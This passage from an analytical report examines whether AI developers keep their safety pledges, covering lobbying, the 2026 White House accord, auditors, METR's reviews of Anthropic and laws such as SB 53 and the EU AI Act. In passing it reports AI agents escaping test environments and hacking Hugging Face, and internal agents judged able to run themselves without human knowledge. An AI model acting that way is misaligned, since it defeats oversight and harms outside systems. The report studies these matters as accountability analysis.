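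A promise to slow down if all rivals do the same costs a company nothing until they agree. Suppose slowing down would cost the company 100, and it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that all its rivals will accept. The expected cost of the promise is then 5, so if the promise brings goodwill worth 10, even a company with no wish to slow down will make it. If the chance of agreement rose to 20 percent, the expected cost would be 20, and the insincere company would not make the promise. The promise is therefore better evidence of sincerity when agreement is more likely.

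A conditional promise isn't evidence of bad faith, since a careful company may also fear handing the lead to someone worse. Sincere companies may differ from insincere ones in whether they do anything to make an agreement more likely.

OpenAI took a small step when it decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. The aim was to give developers a shared measure of progress, but publishing it also gives competitors some information about OpenAI's research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, however, that the company left open where the first limit should be and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

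### Lobbying on safety laws

A law is the most obvious way to make every competitor slow down at once. A company that would be careful if its rivals were careful too should therefore welcome such a law, at least a well-designed one.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. OpenAI had promised much the same thing at the AI Seoul Summit three months before it opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

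OpenAI's preference for federal rules may have been sincere, since different laws in fifty states would be a burden. But Congress had passed none, so in practice the company was choosing between a state law and no law. Its opposition to the bill is a reason to doubt its pledges, because the bill would have let outsiders enforce something close to what it had already promised.

Support for a law is harder to interpret. Anthropic endorsed the weaker California law on safety frameworks that took effect in 2026, but it already had such a framework, so the law required little of it and more of some competitors. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, backed the 2024 bill, yet xAI has a poor record of keeping its own pledges.

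Spending is somewhat better evidence of commitment to safety than statements are. In 2025 Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's, to become a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. That fits poorly with the call for limits he signed a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using regulation to hold back smaller competitors, and that motive would also explain the donation.

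In October 2026 OpenAI asked governments to require developers to secure their systems, and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. Publishing a position paper requires little sacrifice, so the bills OpenAI supports or opposes when legislators are ready to vote will be more informative.

### What an outsider can infer

The table sorts the acts by whether a pledge required them and by what prompted them. The last column gives a judgement on whether a company with little concern for safety would have done the same.

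| Act | Did an earlier pledge require it? | What came just before | Would a careless company have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | No | No public incident | Probably not, but the expected cost was unclear |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | No, according to Anthropic | No public incident | Possibly, to avoid blame or save computing power |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Not in its safety framework; its contracts already excluded both uses | A government threat, which it resisted | Very unlikely |
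| OpenAI's August pause | Partly | The Hugging Face break-in | Much of it |
| OpenAI's September pause | Not clearly | A small breach, and embarrassing disclosures | Some of it, probably for less time |
| Promises to slow down if rivals do | – | Public calls for a slowdown | Yes |

Anthropic's refusal is the hardest of these cases to explain as publicity. The September pause and the Mythos restriction are weaker evidence of the same kind, and the August pause is weaker still.

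These acts count against the prediction that developers keep only promises that are easy to keep, visible, or in line with what they already planned to do, but they don't refute it. OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks. Anthropic did risk a large share of its revenue, but it did so over limits on use, and it was only one company.

The companies' most expensive actions were also largely unrelated to the text of their safety pledges. Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict Mythos or defy the Pentagon, and it delayed training its next model after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. Someone who read only the frameworks would not have foreseen most of what these companies were willing to give up, and would have expected a pause that Anthropic later decided it could not promise.

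## Pledges given outside review or legal force

For most of the time since 2023, AI developers alone judged whether they had kept their pledges. In 2026 six of them agreed to hire outside auditors, and laws in California and the European Union began to attach fines to promises that had started as voluntary. Research on treaties gives some reason to expect developers to behave better once outsiders can check on them, but also to promise less.

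### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump published the agreement of 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, for example in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

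Mascellino describes the four promises as layers. Each company would monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure someone fixed the problems.

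Unlike the Seoul commitments, none of the four promises commits a company to stop training a model or withhold it when a risk stays too high. The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

Even so, the government took on more work than in 2023, when nobody was responsible for following up. A task force of senior officials held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), two task force members run a working group on the accord, and a third is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not say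 what would happen to a company that was late. The meeting did not discuss new laws.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the task force and the six companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board review is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same January date.

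These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies will write those standards themselves, as they did their capability thresholds after Seoul, so a company that sets an easy standard would pass its audit.

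The accord could also affect public demand for AI laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The environmental experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a pledge by most of an industry would weaken the demand for laws. Trump already opposed new AI rules, so the accord can't explain his position, but he can cite it when others ask for rules.

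### Who counts as an independent auditor

Some supporters of light regulation welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. Self-regulation does have the advantage that companies can change a standard within weeks when a new danger appears, while Congress has not managed to pass any law on frontier AI.

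Most of the doubts concern the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system.

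Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor with no such business, also questioned the auditors' independence in *Just Security* in October. The conflict Desai describes could plausibly arise in AI because few people have the necessary expertise. SaferAI, for example, graded a framework it had helped write.

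Independent audits may not be enough. Compulsory audits had no clear effect in the chemical industry, perhaps because they mostly covered procedures. The accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, which is more useful. They would have to attack the controls themselves to find out, and that takes more time and access than reading the minutes of safety meetings.

### A review process the public cannot read

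The US government also reviews some models before release, under a framework it has kept secret. In the executive order behind it, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine their models before the public could use them (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

Officials finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the developer would limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security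 risks, and it doesn't clearly define either term.

The White House showed participating companies the final text at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That text had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

Joining may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request, and its chief executive called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer.

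The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a determined critic of Trump. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat. Pressure is still a likely part of the explanation, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to its closest rival.

The review framework probably has more influence than the accord on when companies release models, because the accord carries no penalty and the government has shown it can take a model off the market. But the framework's text is secret, unlike the accord's, so employees, journalists and courts can't hold a company to it, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same rules to every developer.

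### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic had already let outsiders examine some of its work before it signed the accord. In February, when it dropped its promise to pause, it committed to regular reports on its models' risks, and METR has reviewed several parts of those reports.

METR (2026) began with a critical review in May, judging that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought its sample and questions were too poor to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

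In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that models would pursue aims their developer did not intend. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

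METR's next assessment was much more detailed. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

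METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Even with such good access, METR was uncertain about much of this and said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Its estimate from test scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

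The comparison with Anthropic's own August report is more relevant to its pledges. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more if the result had been described as roughly two.

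A doubling matters because Anthropic's framework uses roughly that pace to identify the models for which it may have to delay. The public sentence would be hard to call false, since the central estimate was below two. But a reader would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff believed, and only someone with the private version could have noticed the discrepancy.

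METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after publication, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had known of METR's work for months and might have made the announcement anyway, but this is the best example so far of an outside review preceding a change in what a developer admits.

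The public can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

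UN prison inspectors accept a similar bargain when they keep their findings confidential in return for access. But a state that has joined the inspection protocol must let them in, whereas Anthropic set the terms for METR and could offer narrower ones next time. METR may therefore have a reason to be tactful, though its May and November reviews don't seem tactful.

Access to one company also reveals little about the rest. Earlier in the year METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, in a minimal way, without any human knowing. Within weeks OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. An accurate outside warning evidently does not prevent an accident unless the company acts on it.

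### Laws that hold a company to its own words

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a company's published safety framework legally enforceable but leaves most of its content to the company. The act applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons.

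The law also bans misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it kills or injures someone. This helps explain why Axios found that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

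New York's RAISE Act follows much the same plan. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, accept much smaller fines, and bring the text closer to California's law.

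| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who writes the safety framework | The company | The company | The company, but signatories must cover what the code lists |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
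| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The European Commission |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year, so a fine of $1 million would have equaled less than 40 minutes of revenue. Three percent of that revenue would be more than $400 million. A state could charge a company with several violations at once, and a court ruling would also embarrass it, but the fine itself would not deter a developer that expected to gain even one week's sales from an early release.

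How long the state laws will last is also uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). In the same order, he threatened some states with funding cuts.

### Europe's code and the companies that refused it

In the European Union, the legal duty came before the voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the greatest risks and to report serious incidents. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that follow it can show more easily that they comply, while the others must find their own way to do so and can expect more questions.

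The code's chapter on safety and security resembles the companies' own frameworks, with risk levels set in advance and tests before release. It goes further by requiring signatories to send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. Mistral had still published no framework by June 2026, but if any of its models is large enough for the safety chapter to apply, the Commission should have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

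Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market, because some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during such testing.

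### Allegations and findings

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its own framework, which would be illegal under SB 53 as well as a broken promise. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The two disagree about the framework's wording, and only a court could settle that authoritatively, if the attorney general brought a case.

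The Hugging Face break-in led to a different kind of lawsuit. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco whose plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a California law against unauthorised access to computers. They also argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Private plaintiffs can't seek SB 53's fines, so it makes sense that they relied on an older law.

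California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, so the case is likely to depend on what the company should have foreseen and how good its precautions were.

Evidence about what OpenAI knew may come from its own staff. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the break-in. If the report is accurate, the employees' warnings had no effect until journalists and lawyers took an interest.

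### Testing the fifth and sixth predictions

The fifth prediction was that companies would comply better where staff, courts, the press or legislators could use the text of a pledge. Outsiders have started to use these texts. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's release with its framework, and METR compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. It is much harder to show that companies behaved better as a result. SB 53 covers all the largest American developers at once, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with, and several had published frameworks long before it took effect.

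The reported warnings at OpenAI count somewhat against the prediction, at least as it concerns staff. Employees there could apparently see the danger but couldn't make the company act on it. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which may help in future cases, but it doesn't require managers to heed the reports.

More evidence bears on the sixth prediction, that stronger enforcement would raise compliance but mean fewer signatories or less demanding commitments. Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, none of which had a penalty, but refused to sign the European code, which is tied to a law with large fines. New York's legislators had to give up their ban on dangerous releases to get their bill signed. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and Google DeepMind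 and OpenAI had weakened their promises before the law existed, so the timing may be a coincidence. Whatever the reason, California can't now penalise Anthropic for breaking that promise.

The other signatures on the European code are the best evidence against the prediction. Most leading American developers signed it, and xAI signed the safety chapter despite its poor record on its own pledges. But the AI Act would have applied to them even if they had refused, and signing gave them a simpler way to comply. The signatures therefore do not refute the prediction. That would have required companies to make demanding promises, accept real penalties for breaking them, and get nothing in return.

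It is still mostly unknown whether enforcement makes companies keep their promises. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that developers pay attention when the government can take a model off the market, though OpenAI was following an official request rather than a pledge. The fines in SB 53 and the AI Act have had little time to influence anyone. If a court or the Commission decides that a developer broke its own framework, other developers' revisions to their frameworks will show whether they respond by adding safeguards or by promising less.
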